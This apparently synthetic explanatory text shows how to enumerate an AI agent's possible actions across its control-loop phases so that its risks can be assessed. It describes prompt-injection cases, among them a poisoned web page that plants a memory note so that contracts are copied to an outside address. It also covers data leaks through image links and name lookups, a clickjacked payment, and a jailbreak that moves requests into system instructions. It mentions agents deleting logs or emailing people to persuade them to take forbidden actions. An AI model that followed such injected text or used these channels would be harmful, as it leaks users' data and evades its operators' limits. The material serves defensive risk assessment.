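# Enumerating what an AI agent can do, and the risks, through its control loop

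## What an AI agent can do and how its control loop works

An AI agent is a language model in software that lets it choose and carry out actions over several steps, usually towards a goal that a person has set. Agents write and run code, answer customers, search the web, manage calendars and, in some deployments, make payments. Their errors can therefore do more damage than incorrect text, so an organisation has good reason to ask what an agent could do before using it. One way to answer is to enumerate the agent's possible actions through its control loop, the repeated cycle of taking in information, deciding, acting and observing the result. An analyst divides the loop into phases, lists what the agent can reach in each phase, and asks what could go wrong with each action, alone and in combination with others.

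### Chatbots, workflows and agents

Suppose someone wants to move a dentist's appointment to next week. A chatbot can draft the email, which the person then sends. A workflow follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. The code fetches the appointment from the calendar, has a language model write a polite request, sends it and stops. An agent is given the task and a set of actions it can take, and it chooses the steps itself. It might look up the appointment, open the clinic's booking page, find that Tuesday is full, check the calendar for Thursday, and book that day instead.

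Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which the model and its tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A loop makes this self-direction possible. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a three-step loop in which the agent plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the available tools, and observes the outcome, then repeats. They do not count a system without such a loop as an AI agent.

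On the first pass of the dentist errand, the model might write that it needs the date of the appointment (plan). The software then queries the calendar (act), and the result, "Tuesday, 3 p.m.", is added to the text the model works from on the next pass (observe). The fully booked Tuesday on the clinic's page is also an observation, and it changes the next plan. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for outputs that one would associate with planning if a person had produced them, and they don't claim that the underlying process resembles human thought. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that divides the loop into somewhat finer steps, the loop ends when the agent has met the goal, used up its budget or refused to go on. A programmer can also cap the number of passes.

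A workflow's possible paths are written in its code, so a risk assessor can, with patience, trace every branch. An agent's path depends on the results it gets on each pass through the loop, including text from web pages and emails that nobody in the organisation wrote, so the assessor can't trace its full path in advance. The assessor can at least try to list the individual actions the agent could take.

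### The parts of an agent

The model at the centre of the loop takes in text and puts out text. When the errand requires checking the calendar, the model writes a short line with the name of the calendar function and the date. That line has no effect until the harness, the software around the model that runs the loop, turns it into a real query. The harness then feeds the answer back to the model as new input. Reid and colleagues use a separate word, "scaffold", for the software that connects the model to particular tools, but the difference doesn't affect the list of actions, so "harness" can cover both.

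The calendar query is a tool, a function that the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes tools ranging from a calculator to a full desktop environment. The desktop counts as one tool, just as the calculator does, but an agent can use it to do much of what an office worker does in a day, so the number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do.

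Many tools reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which small programs called servers offer tools and data to agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of public MCP servers, records that an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI did not add calendar tools to their own assistants until April and August 2025. In the months between, a user could have connected an agent to a calendar through this third-party server, and an analyst who read only the agent maker's documentation would not have known that this was possible.

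A permission determines what an agent may see, use or change through a tool. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The broader permission lets a mistake or an intruder do more harm with the same tool.

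Memory is information that the system stores and later gives to the model. For example, a user mentions in March that she never takes appointments before ten, and in June the assistant skips the nine o'clock slot. The system can store and reuse a wrong or planted note in the same way.

Such a note could come from prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material the agent reads and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, someone sends a phishing email to an inbox that an agent monitors, and the text of the email leads the agent to download malware. The model receives both the user's request and the email as text, and it has no sure way to tell commands from text it should only read.

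### The action space

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take, given its tools, permissions and environment. A list of tools alone is not enough to determine it. In an example from Stein's study, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive in any of three ways: through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool together with the user's Google login, or a code-execution tool together with API tokens, which are strings that identify an authorised program. An analyst who searched the tool list for "Drive" would find only the first. The second works only if the agent has both the browser tool and the login.

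A little notation helps to keep these elements together. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), a paper on attacks through misleading tool descriptions, a tool call at step *t* is a pair: the tool and its input. The Drive case calls for a third element, the credential. Let *s*ₜ stand for the state at step *t*, meaning everything that bears on what the agent can do next: the conversation so far, the memory, the tools on offer, the logins in force and the condition of the systems outside. The available actions are then

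*A*(*s*ₜ) = { (*k*, *x*, *c*) : in state *s*ₜ, tool *k* can run with arguments *x* under credential *c* }

The release note of July 2026 from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project prints a sample call to a tool named "search" with one argument, the word "otters". Here *k* is the search tool and *x* is "otters". Nothing in the printed call shows whose account the search runs under, which is a good reason to write *c* down separately. (A tool that needs no login has an empty *c*. A plain reply to the user belongs in the set as well, with the text of the reply as its argument.)

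Even a simple agent can take too many actions to list individually. A scheduling assistant, for example, has three tools, for reading the calendar, changing the calendar and sending email. It also has two credentials. The user's own works with all three tools, and a room-booking account works with only the two calendar tools, so five of the six possible pairings of tool and credential work. The possible arguments to these tools are far more numerous. An email of only 200 characters, drawn from 26 letters and the space, can take 27²⁰⁰ forms, or about 10²⁸⁶. The analyst therefore lists kinds of action, such as "send any text to any address in the user's name", each of which covers a vast number of cases.

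What an agent can do is different from what it is likely to do. *Think Twice Before You Act* models the agent's next action as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on its memory and the tool descriptions it sees. A better model or a clearer description shifts the probabilities but doesn't change which actions are possible. The probabilities can also change suddenly. An action that an assistant would normally almost never take may become the most likely one after it reads a particular email.

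The set changes during a run, since it depends on *s*ₜ. If the user's login expires, the scheduling assistant drops from five working pairings to two. The agent's own actions can also enlarge the set. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation for programmers, a server has a tool called "enable_reports". When this tool is called, the server adds a second tool, "sprint_report", and sends out a notice of the change. A client program that has asked for such notices then fetches the updated list of tools. The agent's actions can also create new arguments. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, a server that needs to keep track of something between calls issues a handle, which the model passes back as an argument later. Actions that use the handle are unavailable until a first call has produced it.

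The permissions a system enforces can differ from those in its written policy. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and then rely on that result. If the harness last checked at nine and an administrator withdraws access at noon, the action is still in *A*(*s*ₜ) at one o'clock.

The analyst has to list what an agent can do from its configuration and the surrounding systems, because the agent's own answer can leave out things it has not observed. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for agents with many interdependent tools, describes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice in which the chooser sees only part of the situation. For example, a forgotten administrator's password on the disk is part of the state even if no text about it has reached the model.

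### Action space and autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without human approval, and it can vary while the action space stays the same. Suppose two programming agents have identical tools and credentials, and both can read files, edit them, run tests and publish the result to a live website. One agent's harness waits for a person's approval before every edit and every publication, while the other runs from the first instruction to the live site without stopping. Stein attributes the difference to configuration, not tools, and gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can work either way because it has default permissions in a settings file and a mode that skips all permission prompts. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, separates autonomy from action space in much the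 same way.

The tool can handle the approval step instead of the harness. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a tool can interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation or a missing detail. The head of product at Supabase, a database company, wants to use this before queries that would delete data.

An enumeration should include actions that need approval, because approval depends on a person's answer, and people give poor answers when they have to give many of them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes this problem: a user who must approve many decisions has to approve each one quickly, and considers each one less. The paper treats approval and limits on the action space as two measures that a deployer can combine. People should authorise decisions too important to delegate, such as a large and irreversible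 payment, while some actions should be unavailable to the agent altogether. Unavailable actions leave the list, provided the block holds. The two programming agents therefore get the same list, and the analyst considers their approval rules later, when judging how likely each harm is.

### What the list is for

The main hope is that enumerating an agent's possible actions will put a limit on the harm it can do. The tendency to misbehave comes from the model, as Stein observes, but whether it leads to a harmful action depends on the tools. Agents in ordinary use have deleted live databases and exposed patient records, which was possible because their tools reached those systems. If no combination of tool, argument and credential can move money, neither a confused model nor a clever attacker can move money directly through the agent.

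The list of actions available to an agent covers only what it can do directly. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is not allowed to take a certain action but can send email, so it emails a person outside the system and persuades them to take the action. Any bound on the agent's effects based on the list has to account for what other people and programs do with its output.

A list also shows where an agent can do more than its job requires. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives a software-update agent broad write access to the file system. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, so the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Its job was to install patches, but its permissions also allowed it to delete logs. A careful list would have included that action before anyone asked for it.

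Each entry then shows where a control could go. The organisation could remove the file-deletion tool, restrict the folders that the agent may name as arguments, or issue a credential that cannot write to the logs. MCP now puts the tool's name in the header of each request sent over the web, so a gateway between agent and server can refuse a call without opening the message. Checking the name works well for blocking a tool that should never run, but not for a search tool that leaks a customer's name only with some queries, because the tool's name is the same in every call.

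Other people can also check the written list. Shavit and colleagues recommend that deployers give users a ledger of the actions an agent has taken. Users can compare this ledger with the list made in advance. If the ledger contains an action that isn't on the list, either the analyst missed something or the system has changed since the list was written.

The work runs in this order, since each step uses the product of the one before:

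1. Divide the control loop into phases, so that the search for actions has a definite place to start and to stop.
2. List the tools, interfaces and resources available in each phase.
3. Derive the risks of each listed action, including what happens when the agent takes it at the wrong time or fails to take it.
4. Examine combinations, because actions that are harmless singly can do damage in sequence.
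5. Rank the results, and limit what the agent may do accordingly.

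## Dividing the control loop into phases

Researchers and companies have published schemes that divide the control loop into three to eight parts. Some of these schemes divide the agent into components rather than its work into stages. The choice of scheme affects which capabilities and risks an analyst lists. For example, an analyst whose scheme has no stage for loading stored notes may never ask what those notes could contain.

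### Published schemes

Reid and colleagues divide the loop very simply, into planning, acting and observing. They don't give memory its own step because they count it as part of the software around the model.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also gives three phases, but different ones: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent asked to fix failing software tests might run the tests to see what fails, edit the code, and run the tests again to check the fix. The two test runs are the same action with the same tool and belong to different phases only because their purposes differ.

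Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, use a finer loop of eight stages to sort the attacks and defences in 274 papers:

1. Perception: the agent turns the user's request and its standing instructions into a working version of the task.
2. Retrieval: it looks up relevant documents or memories.
3. Reasoning: it forms intermediate judgements from what it has read.
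4. Planning: it breaks the goal into an ordered set of sub-tasks.
5. Action selection: it picks a particular action or tool call.
6. Execution: it carries the action out.
7. Observation: it reads the result.
8. Reflection: it evaluates its own output or reasoning before giving a final response.

Many systems skip some of these phases. A simple agent may never plan or reflect, and one without a knowledge store has nothing to retrieve. An agent may also repeat selection, execution and observation many times under a single plan. Shahriar and colleagues put memory, the tool interface and the channel between agents outside the loop because all three persist from one pass to the next.

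Other schemes divide the agent by its parts. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists four: perception takes in text, images and data; the "brain" (the language model) interprets instructions and plans; memory keeps information for later use; and action covers the use of tools. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) lists five because it separates tools from action, and the structure of an agent doesn't determine which count is right.

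Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of the company's map of AI security risks, divides an agent into four main components. "Application and perception" collects the user's instructions and other input, such as a recently opened document. The reasoning core produces a plan and a series of tool calls. "Orchestration" covers the services the core relies on, which are memory, tools, reference documents and any auxiliary models, such as a safety classifier. "Response rendering" formats the agent's answer for display in the user's application.

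### A poisoned web page in two schemes

One example shows the differences. On Monday, an employee asks an assistant to compare suppliers. One supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to remember that all contracts should also go to an outside "archive" address. The assistant saves the instruction as a note. On Thursday, in a new session, the employee asks it to email a contract to the company's lawyer, and the assistant copies in the archive address. The table places each event according to the published definitions of the stages.

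| Event | Three steps | Eight stages |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for a comparison | before the loop | perception |
| The model picks a page and the harness fetches it | plan, act | action selection, execution |
| The page's text reaches the model | observe | observation |
| The model settles on saving a note | plan | reasoning, action selection |
| The harness writes the note to memory | act | execution |
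| The employee asks for the email | before the loop | perception |
| The harness loads the note | no step | retrieval |
| The model adds the archive address | plan | reasoning, action selection |
| The email goes out | act | execution |

Both schemes cover the web page as an entry point, but the three-step scheme has no step for loading the note on Thursday. An analyst who looked only at Thursday's session would see a legitimate request, then a plan with an extra recipient, and no source for that recipient. The eight-stage scheme has a retrieval stage, which prompts the analyst to ask where retrieved notes came from, but it has no stage for writing to memory. The write falls under execution if the model calls a memory tool, and under no stage if the harness saves notes automatically.

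The eight-stage scheme also separates decisions that the three-step scheme groups under "plan". On Monday the model accepted the hidden text as a genuine instruction (reasoning) and then chose to call the memory tool (action selection). The distinction helps explain the failure, though an analyst can rarely confirm from outside which of the two went wrong. Neither scheme shows whose login sent the email, and the login determines whether the lawyer and the company's mail filters would treat the email as the employee's own.

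An attack often enters the control loop at one stage and makes the agent fail at another. Shahriar and colleagues could locate the failure in 78 attack papers. It occurred at reasoning in 54 of them and at action selection in 41, but at retrieval and observation in only five each. (One paper can count towards several stages.) Yet of the 74 papers with an identifiable entry point, 24 described attacks through a tool's response and 20 described attacks through what the agent observed in its environment. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study and don't measure how often attacks happen. They are still a good reason to record, for each event, both where the material came in and where the agent acted on it.

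Google's map also includes response rendering, which is easy to miss in both loops as a way for data to leave. Suppose the assistant has no email tool. The hidden text could still tell it to include an image in its reply, with the contract's details in the image's web address. When the employee's application displays the reply, it requests the image from the attacker's server and sends the details there, without the agent calling a tool. Google lists image links among the ways an agent can leak data, and an analyst with a "response rendering" entry has a reason to look for them.

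### Phases and components

A phase is a stretch of the agent's work, while a component is a part that exists throughout, so components don't correspond one-to-one with phases. Memory is the clearest example. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves notes as it works and, at the start of every session, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, whichever comes first. An analyst who lists memory only under retrieval misses the saving, and one who lists it only as a tool misses the loading, which happens without a tool call.

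Credentials also apply across phases. An agent that operates a graphical interface inherits the user's full privileges for the session without logging in again, as Shahriar and colleagues point out, and its actions look the same as the user's in later logs. The supplier assistant might open the contract and send the email under one login. If the analyst records that login only in the phase where the agent sends the email, the list will omit everything the agent can read with it.

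Dividing an agent by component makes work easy to assign, since the team that runs the memory store can examine it. Zhang and colleagues object that most such studies treat components as isolated, although the most dangerous threats often arise where components interact, as when a wrong retrieval misleads the planner. A component list also leaves out the time between steps. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues exploited the delay between when an agent views a screen and when it clicks. They placed a harmless-looking button over a hidden element, and a single click submitted a payment in a logged-in session. A component list would show this attack only as one browser tool working normally.

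Adding labels doesn't by itself restore the order of events. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) label each threat by the parts it affects, the trust boundaries it crosses, the security properties it violates and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tested it. The supplier case would get labels for reasoning, memory and tools, and for the boundary between the agent and its environment. As Baek and colleagues state, the labels don't record sequence. An attack that wrote to memory before sending the email would therefore get the same labels as one that wrote to memory afterwards, although only the earlier write could have caused the email.

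Some schemes therefore cross the two divisions in a grid. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sets seven layers of an agent system against four time scales, including a single model call, a single session and a series of sessions. Monday's page and Thursday's email would fall in the cell for memory across sessions. Chu placed 116 papers on the grid, without a second coder to check the placements, and found no published defence for seven of the 28 cells. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) crosses five modules with five stages. The stages describe how an agent modifies itself, from "bootstrap" to "serve", so they don't apply to an ordinary task. The paper also rates 17 of the 25 cells critical and seven high, which gives an analyst little help in deciding where to begin. A grid is more useful for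 checking coverage, because an analyst can see which cells are empty and check whether nothing belongs there or nobody looked.

For a single agent, a simpler table is enough, with the phases across the top, one row for memory and one for each credential. Each cell records whether the agent reads, changes or uses that item in that phase. The supplier assistant's memory row would have "reads" at the start of a session and "changes" in any phase where the assistant saves a note.

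### Where to draw the boundaries

Two rules can decide how many phases an agent needs. They are a synthesis, and none of the schemes above states them in this form:

- Split a phase wherever trust, authority or the responsible party changes.
- Merge neighbouring phases that share all three.

Trust here means how far the system can rely on a text having come from someone entitled to instruct it. Authority is what the software may do at that point, and under which credential. The responsible party is the person or organisation that runs that part and could correct it. Chu's seven layers come closest to the splitting rule because they are meant to have separate trust boundaries. Baek and colleagues record the boundary an attack crosses separately from the part it affects.

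Responsibility can change within what most schemes call a single step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a sample list of tools for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, that includes a tool for running commands on the user's machine and a weather tool from an MCP server. OpenAI's sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections that a command can reach, covers only the command tool. The operator of an MCP server has to enforce limits on that server's tools. Calls to the two tools are both "acting" in the three-step loop and "execution" in the eight-stage loop, but the splitting rule puts them in different phases because different parties are responsible for restraining them.

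The weight a model gives to a piece of text can change without any new text arriving. The harness labels each piece of the model's input with a role, and the model gives more weight to a system instruction than to a user's message. Some harnesses rewrite the user's request as a goal and put it among the system instructions, which gives the user's words more weight than they had. Shahriar and colleagues report a test by Chiang and colleagues on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. By itself, the model refused every malicious request. When Chiang and colleagues moved the request into the system instructions, had the model generate its actions step by step, and fed it a running record of events, clear refusals fell to 53.3 per cent. When they left the request in the user's message, every attempt to get round the refusals failed, even with the other additions in place. Newer models may give different figures,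 but how the harness assembles the input is clearly worth examining, and a label such as "perception" makes it easy to overlook.

Applied to the supplier assistant, the rules give seven phases. The table assumes that the company runs its own mail server and file store.

| Phase | Origin of the text | Authority | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | the employee | none yet | the employee |
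| Load notes and files | mixed, including earlier web pages | the employee's login, reading | the company |
| Decide | everything read so far | none, since the output is only text | the model's provider |
| Open web pages | the model | no login | the website's owner |
| Read web pages | strangers | none | the website's owner |
| Save notes and send email | the model | the employee's login, writing | the company |
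| Reply | the model | whatever the application does with links and images | the application's maker |

Saving a note and sending an email have very different consequences, but they share all three properties, so they form one phase. The analyst separates their consequences later, when examining each action. If the company required a manager's approval for each email, the responsible party would change between the proposal and the sending, and the phase would split. The opening phase would also split if the assistant could start work on its own when an email arrives. Google's map allows for such automatic starts, which would let a stranger set off a run.

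Simpler agents need fewer phases. One that answers questions from a single company database, with no memory or web access, might need only three: receive the question, decide, and query the database. Giving the answer would need a separate phase only if the display did more than show text.

An analyst can test a division against the record of a real run. Claude Code, for instance, writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. The division has a gap if an item fits no phase, and an unclear boundary if an item fits two. In the supplier case, the mail server's confirmation that it sent the email fits none of the seven phases, so the analyst has to widen "load notes and files" to cover everything the company's systems return.

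### Whether the phases match the model's workings

One could object that these boundaries are artificial, because a modern model may interpret a page, plan, check the plan and choose a tool in a single pass, with no point where planning ends and tool selection begins. Google and Anthropic, which both build agents, partly agree. Google acknowledges that one large model may do both the reasoning and the planning, and Anthropic writes that its own three phases "blend together".

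The objection succeeds against the finest schemes. Bolin shows that in Codex, the harness receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and encrypted content it can't read, so an analyst can't check whether a fault arose in reasoning or in action selection. The merging rule also places both stages under "decide", because they work from the same text, neither can yet affect anything, and one provider runs both. Reflection belongs there too when the same model reviews its own output in the same pass, but it becomes a separate phase when a different model or a person reviews the output and can block the action.

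The objection does not reach the boundaries that the enumeration uses, because those lie outside the model. Bolin's account of the Codex loop makes them concrete. On each pass the model returns either a request for a tool call or a final message to the user. Anthropic describes the same two outcomes in the documentation for its agent development kit. After a call, the harness appends the output to the prompt. With *p*ₜ for the prompt at step *t*, *y*ₜ for what the model returns, *r*ₜ for the tool's result, and the plus sign for joining texts end to end:

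*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ + *y*ₜ + *r*ₜ

Each term passes through the harness, where software can record or stop it, whatever happened inside the model. A planning step can also pass through the harness. When the model calls Codex's "update_plan" tool, the harness receives the plan in the same form as any other request. The formula also shows that a poisoned page stays in the prompt for every later step of the conversation, so the "decide" phase continues to use text of mixed origin.

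When a long conversation pushes the prompt past a set limit, Codex replaces the prompt with a shorter list that stands for the conversation so far, and part of that list is encrypted. The analyst can see that the prompt was replaced but can't fully read what was kept, and so has to assume that a hidden instruction may have survived.

The reply also depends on the model's inputs and outputs passing through the harness. Codex's sample tool list includes a web search that OpenAI's interface provides. If a provider runs such a search on its own servers, the query and results may never pass through the harness that the analyst is examining. The "decide" phase then has its own input and output, and the analyst has to ask the provider what data they carry.

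## Listing the tools, interfaces and resources at each phase

After defining the phases, the analyst lists, for each one, every tool the agent can call, every other interface through which information or effects pass, and every resource the agent can use. For the supplier assistant, the first entries are obvious because the company gave it a browser, an email tool, a memory and access to files. Most of the work is finding out what each of these lets the agent do, and what else it can reach that nobody thought of as a tool.

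### What to record

A name alone, such as "send_email", doesn't give enough information to assess a tool. The table shows a fuller entry for the supplier assistant's email tool, with invented values.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Phase | Save notes and send email |
| Tool or interface | "send_email", on the company's mail server |
| Operations and arguments allowed | Send a message to any address, with any text and any attachment from the file store |
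| Data read | The attached files and the company address book |
| State changed | A new message in each recipient's mailbox and in the employee's "sent" folder |
| Credential | The employee's login, which can also read and delete mail |
| Who controls the other end | The company, then whoever owns the recipient's address |
| Reversibility | None once the message leaves the company |
| Rate or spending limit | 50 messages a day, with up to 100 recipients each |

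The limit of 50 messages allows 5,000 deliveries a day, so an analyst should work out the largest effect that a limit permits, and write "none" where there is no limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop*, a 2026 paper on endless loops in agents, looks for places where an agent can repeat a costly or state-changing action without an effective bound. An entry with "none" in this field may be one of those places.

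The credential field often makes an entry much longer. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a checklist for security staff, includes a question about whether the agent has its own identity, with access only to the data and tools it needs. The supplier assistant uses the employee's login, so the analyst has to find out what that employee can do in the mail system.

A tool can connect to a system that doesn't belong to the company it is named after. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) reproduces code from a supposed Google Maps server. The code starts with Google's address, then assembles a different numeric address from character codes and contacts that one. An analyst who listed Google as the owner of the system it connects to would be wrong, and a text search of the code for web addresses would find only Google's.

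An entry on reversibility needs to say who can undo the action and by when. If the file store keeps deleted files for 30 days, the entry for deletion might read "by the IT team, within 30 days".

Some harnesses already store part of this record. *Agentao* (2026) describes one that stores details of each capability, including its name, description, input format, whether it is marked read-only and whether it requires confirmation. An analyst can start from such a record, but should check a "read-only" flag before relying on it. If the analyst can't find the answer, the entry should read "unknown" so that later readers know the question is still open.

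### Four sources for the list

An analyst can draw the entries from declared tool definitions, the permissions attached to credentials, the software's network and file access, and logs of actual runs. Each source omits actions that may appear in another.

**Declared definitions** are the quickest to collect. An MCP server supplies each tool's name, description and input format, and the analyst can request the same list that the agent receives. But developers write the descriptions, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It found that 11.3 per cent of the tools had no description and another 9.93 per cent had one that didn't match the code. At least one mismatched tool appeared on 35 per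 cent of the servers.

The most common mismatch was a description that listed functions the code lacked, which adds actions to the inventory that the agent can't take. Undeclared side effects, which made up 24.8 per cent of the mismatches, leave out actions it can take. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool that searches local files by name and also uploads the search text to a remote server. Descriptions can also misstate what a parameter means. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, counted 3,449 such cases.

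**Permissions attached to credentials** come from the system that issued each login or token. These permissions show what the agent could do in that system through any tool. The supplier assistant's email tool can only send, but the employee's login might also allow deleting mail and forwarding all incoming messages to another address. The assistant could use those permissions if its browser were logged in to the mail website. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites security guidance that recommends limiting both the tools an agent sees and the permissions behind them, so the inventory needs to include both. Listing credential permissions leaves out every action that requires no login, such as opening a public web page or writing to a temporary folder.

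**Network and file access** depends on the settings of the operating system or container, a closed-off environment in which a program runs. This access matters most for MCP servers on the user's own machine. Bühler and colleagues explain that these servers often run with the agent's full operating-system privileges and no isolation. A weather server on an employee's laptop could then read any document the agent's software can read, even if the server's description mentions only forecasts.

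Bühler and colleagues also provide a checklist for this source. It lists 18 permissions for MCP servers, which they derived from Android's permission system after comparing it with that of Apple's desktop computers. The permissions include reading, writing and deleting files, reading environment variables (settings that often hold passwords), running commands, making and accepting network connections, capturing the screen, and using the clipboard. The categories are broad. For example, "Outgoing network access" covers both fetching a forecast and uploading a contract. Likewise, a rule that allows connections to the mail server doesn't show whether the agent can delete mail.

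**Logs of actual runs** show the agent's actions and the arguments it used, including actions that nobody declared. What they include depends on where the software records them. Shi and colleagues describe a weather tool whose code also saves the city to a history, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The harness's log would contain only the city and the forecast. A network log would show the connection to the analytics service, and a file log might show the saved history. An analyst with only the harness's log can check what the model asked for, but not everything that happened as a result.

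### Comparing declared with observed actions

Setting the declared actions beside the logged ones exposes omissions in both. Suppose the company has logs from 500 runs of the supplier assistant, taken at the harness, the network and the mail server. The comparison might produce these four cases:

| Action | Declared | Observed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | yes | yes | Compare the logged recipients and attachments with the entry |
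| Contact an analytics company | no | yes | Add an entry and find the code responsible |
| Delete a stored file | yes | no | Keep the entry |
| Forward all incoming mail | no | no | Look for it in the login's permissions |

The analyst adds the analytics connection to the list and checks whether the tool changed after the company approved it. The analyst also has to compare the arguments and destinations in the log with those on the list. If the list allowed email only to company addresses and the log contained an outside address, the analyst would miss it by comparing only tool names.

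File deletion presents a temptation, because 500 runs without a deletion look like a reason to strike it off. If an action has probability *p* of occurring in any one run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it appears in none of *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent takes an action once in 1,000 runs on average, the probability that a log of 500 runs contains no trace of it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. If 500 runs include no deletions, the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an assistant that ran 1,000 times a day would delete files in about six runs a day.

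That calculation also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, but a planted instruction can make them differ. More logging doesn't solve this, because a log contains only actions that the agent took in the circumstances it met. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to methods that reconstruct an agent's structure from records of its runs, because they miss any hidden capability that never produces an observed effect.

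The mail-forwarding rule appears in neither column and can be inferred only from the login's permissions. Instead of waiting for the model to choose the action, the analyst can try it directly in a test copy of the system, using the agent's credential and a harmless target. If the test server accepts the rule, the credential permits the action, and the analyst must then check whether any of the agent's tools can send that request.

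### Interfaces that lists often omit

Some interfaces don't look like tools, and others look read-only but can change things. To find them, the analyst can ask in each phase what text comes in, what text goes out, and what else changes.

**Search queries** go to the company that runs the search engine. If the supplier assistant searches for a competitor's price and includes the confidential price from a draft contract in the query, it has disclosed the draft price to that company. A search is therefore an outward channel, an action that can carry information out of the system, even though the agent uses it to get information. Opening a web page is also an outward channel, because the page's address can contain data, as can the address in an image link. Google adds that an agent can leak information by creating a document and sharing it with an attacker.

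**Name lookups** can leak data even if a firewall blocks the connection to a website. Before connecting, a computer asks a name server for the numeric address that belongs to the site's name. Whoever runs the name server for "example.com" can receive a request for "price-80000.example.com" and read the figure in it. The inventory should record which name servers the agent's software can query and whether it can look up any name or only approved ones.

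Bühler and colleagues built a container for MCP servers that looks up each approved domain name in advance, adds the resulting IP addresses to its firewall rules, and blocks all other traffic. But one IP address can serve many websites, so the entry should list the addresses as well as the names.

**Package installation** brings in code that other people wrote, and some packages run code while they install. In the same container, packages install from a public registry before the network restrictions apply, so the installation step can reach places that the running server can't. An inventory that starts with the user's request would omit this step, so set-up needs its own entry. A programming agent that can run commands may also install packages during a task.

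**Shared files and settings** connect tools that seem separate. In an example from Santra and colleagues, a news tool stores its access token in a settings object that another tool can also read. The second tool synchronises the user's preferences by sending the whole object, including the token, to a different server. Neither tool's description mentions the token. The settings object should have its own entry, listing every tool that reads or writes it.

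**Memory** needs the same treatment, and the list should also record whose sessions load it. Google warns about systems that fail to isolate memory between users. In such a system, one employee's stored note could affect another employee's task. A shared calendar can also carry instructions into a later task. Google describes a calendar invitation containing a hidden rule that makes the agent open the front door when the user says an unrelated word.

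**Error messages** enter the prompt like any other result. When the supplier assistant requests a missing page, the website's owner writes the text of the error, which could contain an instruction. Errors from the company's own systems may include file paths, database names or even credentials, which the agent could then repeat in an email or a search. Each tool's entry should cover what the tool returns on failure as well as on success.

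The list should also include logs. Google points out that an application's log may store entire interactions, including data from connected tools. Someone without access to the contracts could read them in the log.

### Automated discovery

Software can do part of this work by analyzing the agent's code. *Agent Audit* (2026) presents a scanner for Python agents that looks for exposed credentials and risky data flows, and checks MCP configuration files for excessive privileges. Other systems try to produce the list of capabilities, and their developers have measured how much they find.

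Santra and colleagues' system, ACaM, first finds the tools by looking for the standard ways programming frameworks register them. It then maps the channels between them, such as files, shared variables, databases and network calls, and labels the data in each as public, internal or secret. Next it traces where the data can go and produces a profile of each component with 19 properties, including whether it reads secrets, writes files, starts other programs or communicates with the outside. A language model answers only the questions that can't be settled from the code's structure, such as whether a condition checks a user's privileges, and it can't change what the code analysis has established. If the analysis can't resolve a piece of code, the system marks it "unknown" instead of safe.

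The team tested ACaM on 24 hand-annotated agents. Its average recall, the share of correct values it recovered, was 99.1 per cent. Code analysis without a language model reached 93.6 per cent, and language models without code analysis reached 85.3 per cent, even when the team took the best of 12 configurations for each agent. The full system took about a minute and cost 77 cents per agent.

Fourteen of those 24 agents were copies of the other ten with planted leaks, so the set was based on only ten distinct agents. ACaM's combined score for precision and recall was 97.3 per cent on the ten unmodified agents and 98.3 per cent on the whole set. The team also ran ACaM on 43 real agents, including those ten, and confirmed by hand all 123 of the most serious paths it reported. That check shows that those paths exist, but not how many others ACaM missed.

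ACaM analyses only Python, and it can't analyse a remote service without the service's code. It may also miss that a program reads a secret file if the program builds the file's path at run time. The list for an agent that relies on other companies' servers would therefore have many "unknown" entries, which the analyst could fill only by asking those companies or testing the services.

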